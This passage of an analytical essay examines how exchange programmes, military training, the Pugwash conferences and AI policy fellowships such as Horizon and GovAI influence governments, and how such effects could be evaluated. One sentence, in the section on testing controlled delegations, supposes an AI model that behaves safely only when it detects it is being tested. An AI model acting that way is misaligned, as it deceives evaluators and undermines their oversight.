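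Some of the apparent influence of studying in the West may come from attending university anywhere. In The Journal of Politics Blog's *Can You Teach Democracy?*, Mark Nieman and Max Allamong report that leaders with any university education were more likely to introduce democratic reforms than leaders without one. Only those who had studied in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand were also more likely to reform the courts, protect human rights and open up trade. Leaders with degrees in economics or law were the most likely to do so. Nieman and Allamong think this is because British and American universities give students a broader curriculum and more chance to argue with their teachers. Families who can send a child to such universities may also differ from those who can't.

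Even if these effects are real, a fellowship's funder can learn little from them about what to expect. The leaders spent formative years at university, often decades before they took power, and then had authority that hardly any fellowship alumnus will ever have. Looking only at leaders also leaves out the third step, getting access to the person who decides, which is the hardest for most participants.

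### Training foreign soldiers

Military training reaches people in mid-career, and the United States provides a great deal of it. Martinez Machain (2021), in *Exporting Influence*, counts 72,245 trainees from 139 countries in 2017, two-thirds of them from Afghanistan. She argues that living and studying with Americans gives officers an affinity for the United States, which can lead their countries to vote with it more often in the United Nations General Assembly. She found some support for this, depending on the country and the type of programme. But countries that rely on American aid or protection have other reasons to vote with the United States, and they are also likely to receive more training. Diplomats cast the votes, so an officer's affinity can affect them only indirectly. A country can also vote with the United States without adopting any of its norms.

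Training can have effects that its sponsors did not want. The main American programme for foreign officers, International Military Education and Training, explicitly teaches that soldiers should obey civilian governments. Yet in data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009, military-backed coup attempts took place in 5.3 per cent of the country-years with this training and 2.7 per cent of those without. The link remained after controlling for wealth, democracy, earlier coups and other aid. The predicted risk of an attempt was roughly twice as high at the 75th percentile of trainee numbers as at the 25th.

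The political scientists who analysed these data think this happens because training gives the army something its government can't take back. A ruler who receives weapons or money can spend what he saves on bodyguards and rival security forces. But an officer keeps his skills, prestige and network of former classmates. Amadou Sanogo, who led the 2012 coup in Mali, had trained in four American states and wore a US Marine Corps pin. Other American military aid had no such link with coups, which fits this explanation.

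Selection could still account for some of the result. The United States looks for trainees with leadership potential, which is also useful for leading a coup, and it gives more help to poor and newly democratic countries, where coups are more common anyway. But American law cuts off the training after a coup against an elected government, which should weaken the correlation. *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups* disputes the finding for recent years, reporting no average relationship between the programme and coup attempts from 1991 to 2012. It criticises earlier work for combining Cold War data with later data. Jordan, for example, has received a lot of training and had very few coup attempts.

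Course content may explain part of the disagreement. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, analysed 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the US Army trained Latin American soldiers. Counterinsurgency courses, which deal with enemies inside the country, increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses in conventional warfare strengthened civilian control. Counting trainees without separating the courses would mix these opposite effects. AI fellows also gain skills, contacts and prestige, which they can use to argue for a national race to build stronger AI as well as for safety rules.

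A survey of Turkish officers in 2024 came closer to measuring the personal ties that training is supposed to create. The analysis covered 184 officers, 59 of whom had trained in the United States. Each imagined commanding a unit on the Syrian border and receiving an informal request from another officer, described to some as American and to the rest only as foreign. Among those with American training, 19 of the 31 who read about an American said they would probably help him, compared with 6 of the 28 who read about a foreigner. Among those without American training, only about 7 per cent said they would probably help, whichever version they read. Officers with American training were also more willing to ask an American for a favour, so they expected help in return.

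The researchers randomly varied whether the foreigner was described as American, but they could not randomise who trained in the United States. In separate interviews, most of ten retired officers said they had gone there to advance their careers, and several had been sceptical of Americans beforehand. This makes it less likely that only admirers of America went. But officers with American training were also three times as willing as their colleagues to help a foreigner whose nationality was not given, and that difference may have existed before they left. Most respondents were retired and were recruited through chains of personal contacts. The request was also hypothetical, so they could agree to help without having to do anything.

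Most of this research suggests that exchanges have some effect, but the agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems. If the same kinds of countries and people keep choosing to take part, many of the studies could share the same bias.

### Experiments with mayors in Brazil

Brazil suits experiments on governments because it has 5,570 municipalities whose elected mayors have real power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with the help of the national confederation of municipalities.

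In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The researchers gave them tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and the officials could trade tickets for the result of a real trial of such a programme. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who learned a result generally moved their estimate towards it, and moved it further when the trial was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimate. They showed little tendency to accept only evidence that suited them.

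The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter explained the letters and described trials in which they had made people more likely to pay. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

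Comparing the mayors who came with those who stayed away would have brought back the selection effect, since the keener ones came. A lottery avoids this if researchers compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not, and only then adjust for attendance:

effect of attending = (adoption among invited − adoption among uninvited) ÷ share of invited who attended

An effect of 10 points with 38 per cent attendance means that the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 points, or roughly 33 extra municipalities out of 881. That is a large effect for a 45-minute talk. The result is also the best evidence so far that informing officials can change what their governments do, because the lottery rules out most other explanations.

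The experiment does not show exactly what persuaded the mayors. Some may have just learned that the letters existed or remembered that they ought to collect more tax, although the session did not increase the use of financial incentives, another common way to get people to pay. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a plain recommendation, without research behind it, might have worked as well. The mayors' tax officials changed their beliefs too, so the information apparently spread within the town halls.

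Reminder letters are cheap, simple and within a mayor's power. A rule requiring AI companies to test their models before release is none of these, and the companies may fight it. The mayors also already had the power to decide, so the experiment tested only persuasion and action. A former fellow may first spend years trying to get a suitable post and a minister's attention.

### Training officials in Pakistan

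Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tried to change how officials judge evidence in general. The participants were civil servants just entering service, although their title was "deputy minister" and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* calls them senior. Their academy takes about 200 people a year from 15,000 who sit the entrance exam.

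Each official chose a high or low chance of receiving *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to separating cause from correlation. A lottery then assigned them either that book or a self-help book. The officials' choices let the researchers account for how much each person had wanted the training. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote essays about the book and discussed it in a workshop. The self-help group served as a placebo group, with similar attention but no teaching about evidence.

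Four to six months later, the econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy. Its members were also willing to spend 300 per cent more public money on randomised trials, and half as much on correlational data. The researchers asked everyone to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building computer labs in schools, a choice the government was then facing. The share of the econometrics group choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent after its members read a summary of a deworming trial. The placebo group did not shift in the same way after reading the same summary.

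The officials were probably not just trying to please the researchers, who had suggested choosing the computer labs. Only officials who had underestimated the benefits of deworming changed their minds. But the programme gave prizes for the best essays and counted towards graduation, so it rewarded people for taking the book's ideas seriously. Kelman's experiments with rewards are a reason to be cautious about what people say in such a setting. The exam results are harder to fake, but they measure knowledge more than belief. The officials also chose deworming in an exercise, where they did not have to fund their choice. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022), in a registration covering two experiments, list a more practical question, whether such training increases the use of tax policies backed by good evidence.

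Fellowships on AI risk are usually meant to pass on a view of what governments ought to do, as well as skills such as reading evidence. The same researchers came closer to testing this in *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), an experiment that randomly assigned new officials to different schools of thought, one of which stressed the usefulness of empathy. The empathy training raised measured altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. It also doubled blood donations, but only when the blood bank asked for the official's exact blood type. According to the New Economic School, where Mehmood is a professor, trained officials were twice as likely to choose social policies in their official duties a year later.

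This makes it hard to argue that officials' values are fixed by the time they enter government. But the officials learned about empathy from their own country's academy, and the Brazilian mayors heard about letters through an organisation they trusted. A foreign foundation that teaches officials to worry about AI may meet more suspicion. The longest follow-up in any of these experiments was two years, too short to capture a case like that of Alexander Yakovlev, who waited 26 years after leaving Columbia for a leader who would listen to him.

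### A lottery for fellowships

A fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could use the same method. If it had 120 qualified applicants for 40 places, it could choose 40 at random and follow all 120 for several years. Winners and losers would start with similar views and ambitions on average, so later differences would come from the fellowship or from chance. The comparison should include winners who turn down their place, for the same reason that the Brazilian study included mayors who skipped the talk.

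Chance is a serious problem with groups this small. Suppose that 20 per cent of the losers hold a government post dealing with AI three years later. The standard error, which measures how far the gap between the groups would typically vary by luck, is then:

√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/40 + 1/80)) ≈ 0.08

The standard error is about 8 percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, an evaluator would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were almost three times that size, so the fellowship would have to raise the share in government from 20 per cent to more than 40. Combining five cohorts of the same size would reduce the smallest detectable effect to about 10 points, which is a good reason to start early and use the same questions every year.

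Funders who want to choose the best applicants could admit a few outstanding people directly, leave them out of the comparison, and draw lots among the many whom the selection panel can't confidently rank. If governments nominate participants, the organisers could ask each ministry for two names and pick one at random. People who lose the draw may find another fellowship, which would shrink the measured effect, but a funder should want to know what its programme adds to the alternatives people already have.

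If fellows are chosen by lottery, an evaluator can measure whether the fellowship changes their views, brings them into government and leads to them advising someone important. Effects on national laws are harder to measure, because there are only about 200 national governments and they influence one another. An evaluator could compare more units by studying regional governments, regulators or ministries, but few of these bodies control policy on frontier AI.

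### Near misses and paper trails

If a programme won't hold a lottery, evaluators can still learn about its effects from the applicants it rejects. If a panel scores every applicant and admits the top 40, an evaluator can compare people ranked just above the line with people just below it. The person in 40th place is probably much like the person in 41st, so a large difference in their later careers would be evidence of the programme's effect. This method, called regression discontinuity, is one of those taught in the book that the Pakistani officials read.

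This method takes even longer than a lottery because only a few applicants each year are close to the admission cutoff. It also fails if panel members raise the scores of people they want to admit, so the programme has to save the original scores before anyone discusses the final list. The result applies mainly to borderline applicants. A fellowship might help them much more than it helps a top applicant who would have reached the cabinet anyway, or much less.

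Neither comparison shows how an idea got into a particular policy. To find out, an evaluator has to trace the idea through official documents. Each fellow could write down what her government should do about AI, and why, before the programme starts and again at the end. The evaluator could then search ministry memos, consultation papers and successive drafts of a bill for ideas that appear only in the second statement. Distinctive details, such as an unusual definition of a serious incident or a threshold that appears in only one course reading, are more useful than a general call for "safe and trustworthy AI", which could have come from anywhere.

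The evaluator also has to look for other ways the idea could have arrived, such as through diplomats, companies, international reports or a law in a neighbouring country. Checking similar ministries that had no fellows would help, because if the idea reached them at the same time, it probably did not depend on a fellow. It would also help to track ideas that failed, since studying only successes would repeat the selection effect. Even when the idea can be traced to a fellow, the fellow may only have supplied the words for a decision already made, as American scientists may have done for Soviet leaders. Drafts from before the fellow returned are especially valuable, because a testing requirement already in them did not come from the fellowship.

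## When have governments and funders controlled such networks?

Researchers can use a lottery to show that a fellowship changed its fellows, but not to show whose interests the change served. In what is usually called capture, a government or donor uses a network for its own purposes by choosing the participants, setting the agenda or deciding what people say.

Historians know a good deal about outside control of the Pugwash conferences because they have worked in the archives of several countries. Governments controlled their own delegates, and a rich donor spoke in public as if the conferences were his. A British association that several founders had belonged to fell silent because its best-connected members wanted it to. The American and Soviet delegates also settled on a narrower aim than the Japanese delegates wanted, apparently without any outsider telling them to.

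### Governments and their own delegates

The Soviet government sent scientists it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) reports the same practice in Czechoslovakia and China. Vladimir Pavlichenko, an interpreter who worked for the KGB, accompanied the Soviet members of the Continuing Committee, the small group of scientists that ran Pugwash. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) reports that Pavlichenko's presence always affected what they could say in meetings, though a Soviet scientist could talk more freely on a walk with a colleague he trusted.

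Soviet officials also controlled allies' participation, deciding which Czechoslovak scientists could attend and whether the topics were suitable. In 1969 the Czechoslovak group begged the committee not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country the year before. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended.

China attended Pugwash from 1957 until it tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. Gordon Barrett, a historian of Chinese science, found that the Communist Party chose delegates far more for their political suitability than for their scientific knowledge, told them what line to take and questioned them when they came home. He concludes that China used Pugwash to hide its nuclear ambitions, gain influence on the foreign left and improve its image. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the historian John Krige objects that other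 countries had national strategies at Pugwash too, and that Barrett has no evidence that the Chinese delegates fooled anyone. This is a fair criticism of how Barrett reads China's motives, but it doesn't undermine his account of how the delegates were selected and briefed.

The American government controlled fewer people and controlled them less thoroughly. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the arms control agency's advisory board to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Other Americans could attend Pugwash meetings and say what they liked. Krige thinks the government seldom needed to tell them what to say, because someone like Jerome Wiesner would present the establishment's views without prompting.

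Congress had a stronger influence because American participants feared political attacks. Without giving any orders, American politicians affected the date of a Moscow conference and who attended it. The organisers planned it for April 1960, but too few suitable Americans accepted. They moved it to September, in the middle of a presidential election campaign, and several Americans withdrew. Wiesner told the committee that they "might be attacked at home". He also thought that the chemist Linus Pauling, who was in trouble with a Senate subcommittee for refusing to name fellow campaigners, should stay away. The conference opened at the end of November, after the election.

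The British government at first dismissed the conferences as gatherings of a communist front. Sachse reports that once the government saw a use for them, the Foreign Office tried to influence who was in the British delegation and what its members said.

### An association silenced by its own members

British scientists founded the Atomic Scientists' Association in March 1946 and first called for international control of nuclear energy. Their government then decided to build its own bomb. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the vice-presidents who were close to the establishment put "a virtual veto" on antinuclear statements. The association lost any influence on policy and dissolved in 1959.

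Rotblat was the association's executive vice-president, so he knew what happened, but he was also on the losing side. If his account is right, the government did not have to do anything to silence the association. Eminent members give an association its access to ministers, and they have the most to lose when it criticises those ministers. An alumni network of AI fellows could go quiet in the same way once its most successful members worked in a ministry or a large AI company.

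The British dissenters could at least speak elsewhere. Rotblat and Cecil Powell, both veterans of the association, helped to found Pugwash, where their government's allies could not stop them.

### Cyrus Eaton's money

Within days of the Russell-Einstein manifesto in 1955, Cyrus Eaton, who had made his fortune in steel and railways, offered to pay for a conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash. Russell's group did not want a sponsor who set conditions, and had already made plans to meet in India. When the Suez crisis ruined those plans, it accepted Eaton's offer.

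Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. For the third, in Austria, he gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that the Americans raised for their travel. The scientists also came to depend on his assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff, who typed up papers and discussions overnight, nearly 1,000 pages at the second conference. The fourth conference, in 1959, was held without their help, and Rotblat thought it was less effective, probably because it was badly organised.

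Eaton did not choose the participants or set the agenda, and he had little success when he tried to influence what the scientists said. In September 1959 he urged the committee to endorse Nikita Khrushchev's proposal for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, its leading American member, replied that the conferences could bring scientists together only if they avoided taking sides in public.

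Eaton had far more effect on what other people thought the scientists believed. He held his own meetings of academics at the lodge, also called Pugwash conferences, and newspapers rarely distinguished them from the scientists' meetings. In 1958 he told a national television audience that the American surveillance system was more extensive than Hitler's had been. Rabinowitch complained in 1959 that such publicity made the scientists look like "Eaton's puppets". Eaton won the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960.

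In October 1960, Rabinowitch and two American colleagues published a letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They wrote that Eaton had not initiated the conferences and had no say in their content. They added that in future he would come only as a guest and they would not accept his money. The committee's Soviet members thought this was an overreaction. Alexander Topchiev, the senior Soviet member, pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton.

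The break made Pugwash less dependent on one businessman but more dependent on national scientific institutions. That summer, the committee had decided to replace Royon with Pavlichenko, the KGB interpreter, as secretary for the Moscow conference. The Ford Foundation had already refused to pay for a conference, partly because it found Pugwash too political. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that the host country's national science academy usually paid during the 1960s. This funding was steadier than one businessman's, but in several countries the national scientific institutions were also the go-between for scientists and their government.

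Eaton's influence was therefore a fairly mild form of capture, and the American scientists broke with him mainly to protect their standing in Washington. Critics of AI fellowships fear that donors will pick the participants or write the reading list, which would give them much more control than Eaton had and attract much less attention.

### An agenda that narrowed from within

Many Japanese scientists went to Pugwash because they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, an aim they shared with much of the Japanese public. The historian Akira Kurosaki found that in the early 1960s they disagreed with American and Soviet delegates, who took nuclear deterrence as their starting point and discussed how to make it safer. Some of the Japanese scientists thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the Russell-Einstein manifesto.

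Evangelista points out in his introduction to the same review forum that Kurosaki's contrast is a little too simple, because the Americans first had to persuade the Soviet delegates to accept deterrence. Pugwash's best-documented success, Millionshchikov's change of mind about missile defence, was therefore also a step away from what the Japanese wanted.

The way the scientists ran Pugwash favoured the nuclear powers. From 1958 the Continuing Committee had nine members, three each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. A reform in 1962 left those countries with six of the nine seats and gave one to a scientist from India or Japan. The Indian physicist Vikram Sarabhai took it.

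Rabinowitch also wanted participants whom governments would trust. He wrote to Rotblat in 1959 that a channel between governments was impossible without the trust of the "establishments", and that the private meetings did not need people like Powell and Pauling. Powell and Pauling had both signed the manifesto that led to Pugwash.

This is capture only in a loose sense, since no state or donor imposed the narrower agenda. The Americans and Soviets may have been right that limits on missile defence were achievable and abolition was not. A conference that insisted on abolition would probably have lost the participants who could reach the Kremlin or the White House. But the narrower agenda had a drawback. Sachse cites the historian Paul Rubinson's view that scientists on both sides, including at Pugwash, helped to keep deterrence dominant and a complete test ban out of reach.

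A dialogue on AI could narrow in the same way if experts from the leading countries discussed how to test frontier models but stopped asking whether anyone should build them. Participants from countries without frontier models would be the most likely to notice this, but they would also be the easiest to leave out.

### Was Pugwash a Soviet front?

In 1961 the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published an analysis arguing that communists had exploited the conferences. It dealt mostly with Eaton and Russell, whose opinions were public and easy to attack, and much less with what the scientists had discussed. According to a 1980 report to the House intelligence committee, Soviet delegates used the conferences to spread propaganda.

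The columnist Eric Breindel made the charge again in the Washington Examiner's *Pugwashing the Truth* (1995), when Rotblat and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize. He pointed out that Pugwash had campaigned against Reagan's missile defence programme and condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. In 1982 Pugwash met in Warsaw, soon after Poland's communist government imposed martial law and banned the Solidarity trade union. Its governing body refused to move the meeting or issue a statement dissociating Pugwash from the repression. Breindel accepted that only Soviet documents or surviving participants could reveal whether Moscow had created or nurtured Pugwash.

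A network's agreement with Moscow is poor evidence that Moscow controlled it. Pugwash opposed missile defence in the 1980s, but American scientists had held that view in the early 1960s and had taught it to their Soviet colleagues. A better test is how the scientists responded when the Soviet government wanted something they had no reason of their own to give.

In 1960, the Soviet government was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Topchiev formally asked Pugwash to send delegates. A few committee members were inclined to agree. Rotblat argued that the congress was obvious propaganda and that attending would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. He recalls that Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Only Rotblat reported this conversation, and it flatters him. But Topchiev had a plausible motive, because Pugwash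 was useful to the Soviet Union only while influential Americans were willing to attend.

The committee's insistence on discussing the invasion of Czechoslovakia is also evidence against the charge. The Warsaw meeting supports the charge, though perhaps only weakly, because the organisers may have feared that moving it would cost them their Eastern European members, as the argument over Czechoslovakia had. That would still mean that communist governments could influence Pugwash by threatening to leave.

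The Soviet press covered the 1958 Pugwash conference and its public declaration in great detail, which made Soviet policy look as if it had the world's scientists behind it. Rotblat's 2001 claim that the Soviet government had tried to use Pugwash without success is therefore too strong. In a 1998 lecture, he had conceded that a few Soviet participants obviously came to push the party line, but said that most behaved like genuine scientists.

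Using some of the evidence that Breindel asked for, historians have since found that a leading French communist, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, helped Russell draft the manifesto, and that Moscow saw Pugwash as a way to advance its interests. Kraft and Sachse add that the Western organisers knew this and guarded against it. From about 1960, the American and British governments also used the conferences, by sending their own advisers. Soviet hardliners accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

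Moscow ran its own delegation to Pugwash, and sometimes those of its allies, but the evidence does not support calling Pugwash a "front", which implies that Moscow ran the whole organisation. Because of Moscow's control over these delegations, the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted in 1971 that Pugwash was always a non-governmental organisation, which seems a fairer criticism.

### Why control and access go together

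Rotblat and Rabinowitch could speak freely, but officials in London and Washington were suspicious of them. Topchiev had direct access to the Kremlin, though he had to be careful what he said in front of a KGB interpreter. Evangelista calls this the paradox of state strength, because the same centralisation produces both the state's control over scientists and their access to its leaders.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an independent academic has a 50 per cent chance of being persuaded by a new argument and, if persuaded, a 1 per cent chance of putting it to someone who decides policy. The chance of both is 0.5 per cent. An official delegate under government control may have only a 5 per cent chance of being persuaded but a 40 per cent chance of then being heard by a policymaker. The chance of both is 2 per cent, four times the academic's. On these figures, an organiser who invited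 only independent people would have a much more pleasant meeting but probably less influence on policy.

A delegate can also pass on an argument without believing it, simply by answering questions afterwards, as in Zhu Guangya's nightly debriefings in 1988.

A government that controls its delegates may still not listen to them, though. China and the Soviet Union both briefed and questioned their Pugwash delegates in the early 1960s, but there is no sign that Pugwash changed Chinese nuclear policy. China was determined to get the bomb, and nothing its delegates reported could have altered that decision. Soviet leaders, by contrast, had probably not made up their minds about missile defence.

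### Signs that a controlled delegation is listening

One sign is whom the government sends. Rotblat says the Soviet academy used its influence to get its best scientists into the delegation, because it wanted the delegation to match the Westerners. Someone chosen mainly for loyalty may be able to report that the Americans object to missile defences, but unable to explain why or answer a general who disagrees. It also helps if the same people return, as Millionshchikov did, because they can try out the answers at home between meetings.

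Detailed questions are also encouraging, since a delegate who has come only to read out a position doesn't need the answers. But detailed questions about how a weapon works may come from an intelligence officer. A delegate who asks why the other side thinks the weapon is dangerous is more likely to be someone who has to explain the argument at home.

The Soviet government probably wanted more from Pugwash than publicity, since it gave up publicity to keep the talks going. In 1959 Eaton's office sent a questionnaire to scientists around the world about what kind of meetings Pugwash should hold. Of the 5,000 Soviet scientists who received it, 83 per cent replied, compared with 20 per cent in the West, and the great majority wanted large public meetings to influence opinion. Sachse notes that Soviet leaders wanted the same, and the high response rate suggests that the state had encouraged the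 replies. Yet in September 1960 Topchiev agreed to keep the meetings private, because the Americans close to their government would not come otherwise.

Friendliness and joint statements are much weaker evidence. A government can tell its delegates to be friendly and can approve a vague statement in advance. Even open disagreement within a delegation might be staged, although the Soviet delegation's disagreement in 1967 seems to have been real.

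Organisers could test whether a delegation only repeats its government's position by raising a problem that the position does not cover. In a dialogue on AI, they might describe a model that behaves safely only when it detects that someone is testing it, and ask what a regulator should do. A delegation that only repeats the official position will express general support for safe AI, both at that meeting and at the next. If a delegation instead returns six months later with a new objection, someone at home has probably been thinking about the problem.

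## What have AI policy fellowships achieved, and whom do they answer to?

AI policy fellowships have put many technically trained people into policy jobs, most of them in Washington. Few of these programmes send anyone into another country's government, and there is little public evidence that a fellow has changed a government's decision. The best-known programme, the Horizon Fellowship, started with money from one billionaire couple, and critics have accused the grantmaker the couple finances of using fellows to steer American AI policy.

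### How the main programmes work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Its call for 2027, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), requires knowledge of a technology but no policy experience. Engineers, lawyers, doctors and historians have taken part. Junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, earn $78,000 a year. Fellows with at least three years' experience or a doctorate earn $130,000, and senior fellows earn at least $190,000. Horizon pays these salaries, and the host organisation directs the fellows' work.

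Before they start, fellows take about ten weeks of part-time online training, ending with a weekend in Washington. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The 2026 course also covered debates about AI and biosecurity policy, according to the listings website Opportunity Desk. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon does not teach fellows any policy positions. If so, the fellowship would spread a norm, such as that companies should test their models before release, only if fellows already believed in it or picked it up from one another, so the choice of fellows matters more than the syllabus.

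In mid-2026 Horizon added a faster programme for experienced people, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Anthropic had announced a model in April that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, and the White House responded with an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes agencies that lacked the staff to carry out these directives. The federal cybersecurity agency had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, and the Treasury had major new duties but little experience of AI. The fellowship aims to move people into such offices as soon as possible. This looks like one of Checkel's windows of opportunity, with trained people as well as advice already prepared.

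Fellows at GovAI, a research organisation with programmes in Britain and the United States, spend three months there researching a topic of their choice under a supervisor, rather than working in government. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered a stipend of $21,000, and its criteria for applicants included a serious interest in using one's career to help the world through the transition to advanced AI. About 36 people took part in Britain from January to April and about 16 in Washington that summer, judging by GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

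The Federation of American Scientists, which corresponded with Velikhov's committee about missile defence in 1983, now runs an AI safety fellowship. It chose its latest cohort from 3,700 applicants (Federation of American Scientists, *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, 2026). The fellows write detailed policy proposals on subjects such as evaluating frontier models for government use. Unlike Horizon, the federation says openly that it wants its fellows to produce new policy on AI risk.

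TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports that the program placed 15 technologists from its 16th cohort in congressional offices and committees in 2026 to advise on a broader range of subjects, from AI to energy.

### Few fellows cross a border

Horizon and TechCongress place people in the American government but no other. According to a notice posted by Rutgers, every Horizon placement is a US policy role in Washington. GovAI's Washington fellowship accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. None of the programmes described so far sends an American into a foreign ministry or brings a foreign official into an American agency.

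One possible exception is a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists an official of Britain's AI Security Institute who leads its work with national security bodies at home and abroad. Such an official already has a relevant post and access to colleagues who make decisions, which other fellows may need years to get. But someone who works full-time on AI security is unlikely to need a fellowship to become concerned about it, so the fellowship would probably add, at most, new contacts and a better knowledge of American policy.

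People also cross borders after a fellowship ends. GovAI lists the European Union's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US National Security Council among the places where its alumni, affiliates and staff have experience. The list shows that people move between GovAI and these institutions, but not whether they worked there before or after GovAI, or how many were fellows.

Other programmes prepare people for work on AI policy outside the United States and Britain. The Talos Fellowship trains Europeans for AI policy careers in Brussels and helps some of them find placements, mainly at think tanks. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers who study AI risk, and AI Safety Asia trains officials in Asian countries. Talos and ILINA resemble the foundations' work in China in the 1990s because they help build a local profession that a government may or may not consult.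 AI Safety Asia reaches people already in government, as the experiments in Brazil and Pakistan did.

American fellows could still affect other governments indirectly. Horizon has placed people in the State Department, and a fellow there might help write the proposals that American diplomats make abroad. The diplomats would then do the persuading, as they did for much of the ABM Treaty's history.

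### Who may pay for a government's staff

Unlike most employees, Horizon's fellows take orders from an office that does not pay them. American law has allowed this arrangement for decades. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both attribute it to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

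The Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from state governments, universities and certain nonprofits for up to two years, which can be extended by up to two more. The agency and the lender agree on who pays the salary, so a nonprofit can cover all of it. The Act probably does not cover most fellows in Congress, although both articles say it does. Its definition of a federal agency includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of senators and representatives. The House and Senate accept outside-funded fellows under their own ethics rules.

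Someone on loan to an agency must follow federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars people from working on matters that affect their employer's finances. A Horizon fellow's employer is Horizon, which has no stake in any AI company. A donor to Horizon may have a large stake, but the law does not treat the donor's investments as the fellow's or Horizon's, and much of the dispute over Horizon is about this gap.

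Other countries have partial equivalents. Canada's Interchange programme moves people between federal departments and outside organisations, including nonprofits, while they stay on their original employer's payroll. British departments also take staff on loan from outside government. The European Commission mostly borrows staff from national civil services, so a private foundation would usually have to persuade a ministry to lend someone. Some governments forbid officials to take foreign money. India, for example, bars public servants from accepting foreign contributions, so an American foundation could not pay an Indian official's salary as it can a fellow's in Washington.

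### What the reported results measure

In a 2026 job advertisement, Horizon said that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing 35 more that year. It reported a placement rate of 100 per cent. According to the call for 2027, over 90 per cent of alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

These are good results for a programme that sets out to start careers. Of the steps from persuasion to a decision, they measure only whether fellows reach and keep a suitable post, and they do so loosely. "Policy and government" appears to include think tanks, so we can't tell from the figure how many alumni are officials. The placement rate is also less impressive than it looks, because host offices get a specialist whose salary someone else pays. Neither figure measures what fellows believe, whether anyone takes their advice, or what would have happened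 to them without Horizon.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for prospective donors, reports interviews with several fellows, all of whom felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service at the time. Founders Pledge nevertheless thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. It was right to be cautious, because fellows have reason to speak well of a programme that found them a job, and the evaluation did not compare them with rejected applicants, who may also have found policy jobs.

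Zwetsloot's experience suggests the real gain could be large for engineers and scientists. While hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, he met many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them seemed risky, and it was often easier to find policy people and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship that trains technical people and pays for their first year removes most of that risk. The gain is probably smaller for the Rapid Response Fellowship, whose recruits already have experience, though getting them into an office six months sooner could matter a lot in a crisis.

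Fellows in Congress seem unlikely to take jobs that offices would otherwise have given to someone equally good. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reports that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Most staff who handle AI also cover several other subjects, so a fellow who knows AI well usually adds expertise the office lacked.

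Selection is an even bigger problem for the federation, which had 3,700 applicants, but such a large pool also makes it unusually well placed to pick some of its fellows by lottery.

### Have fellows changed any decisions?

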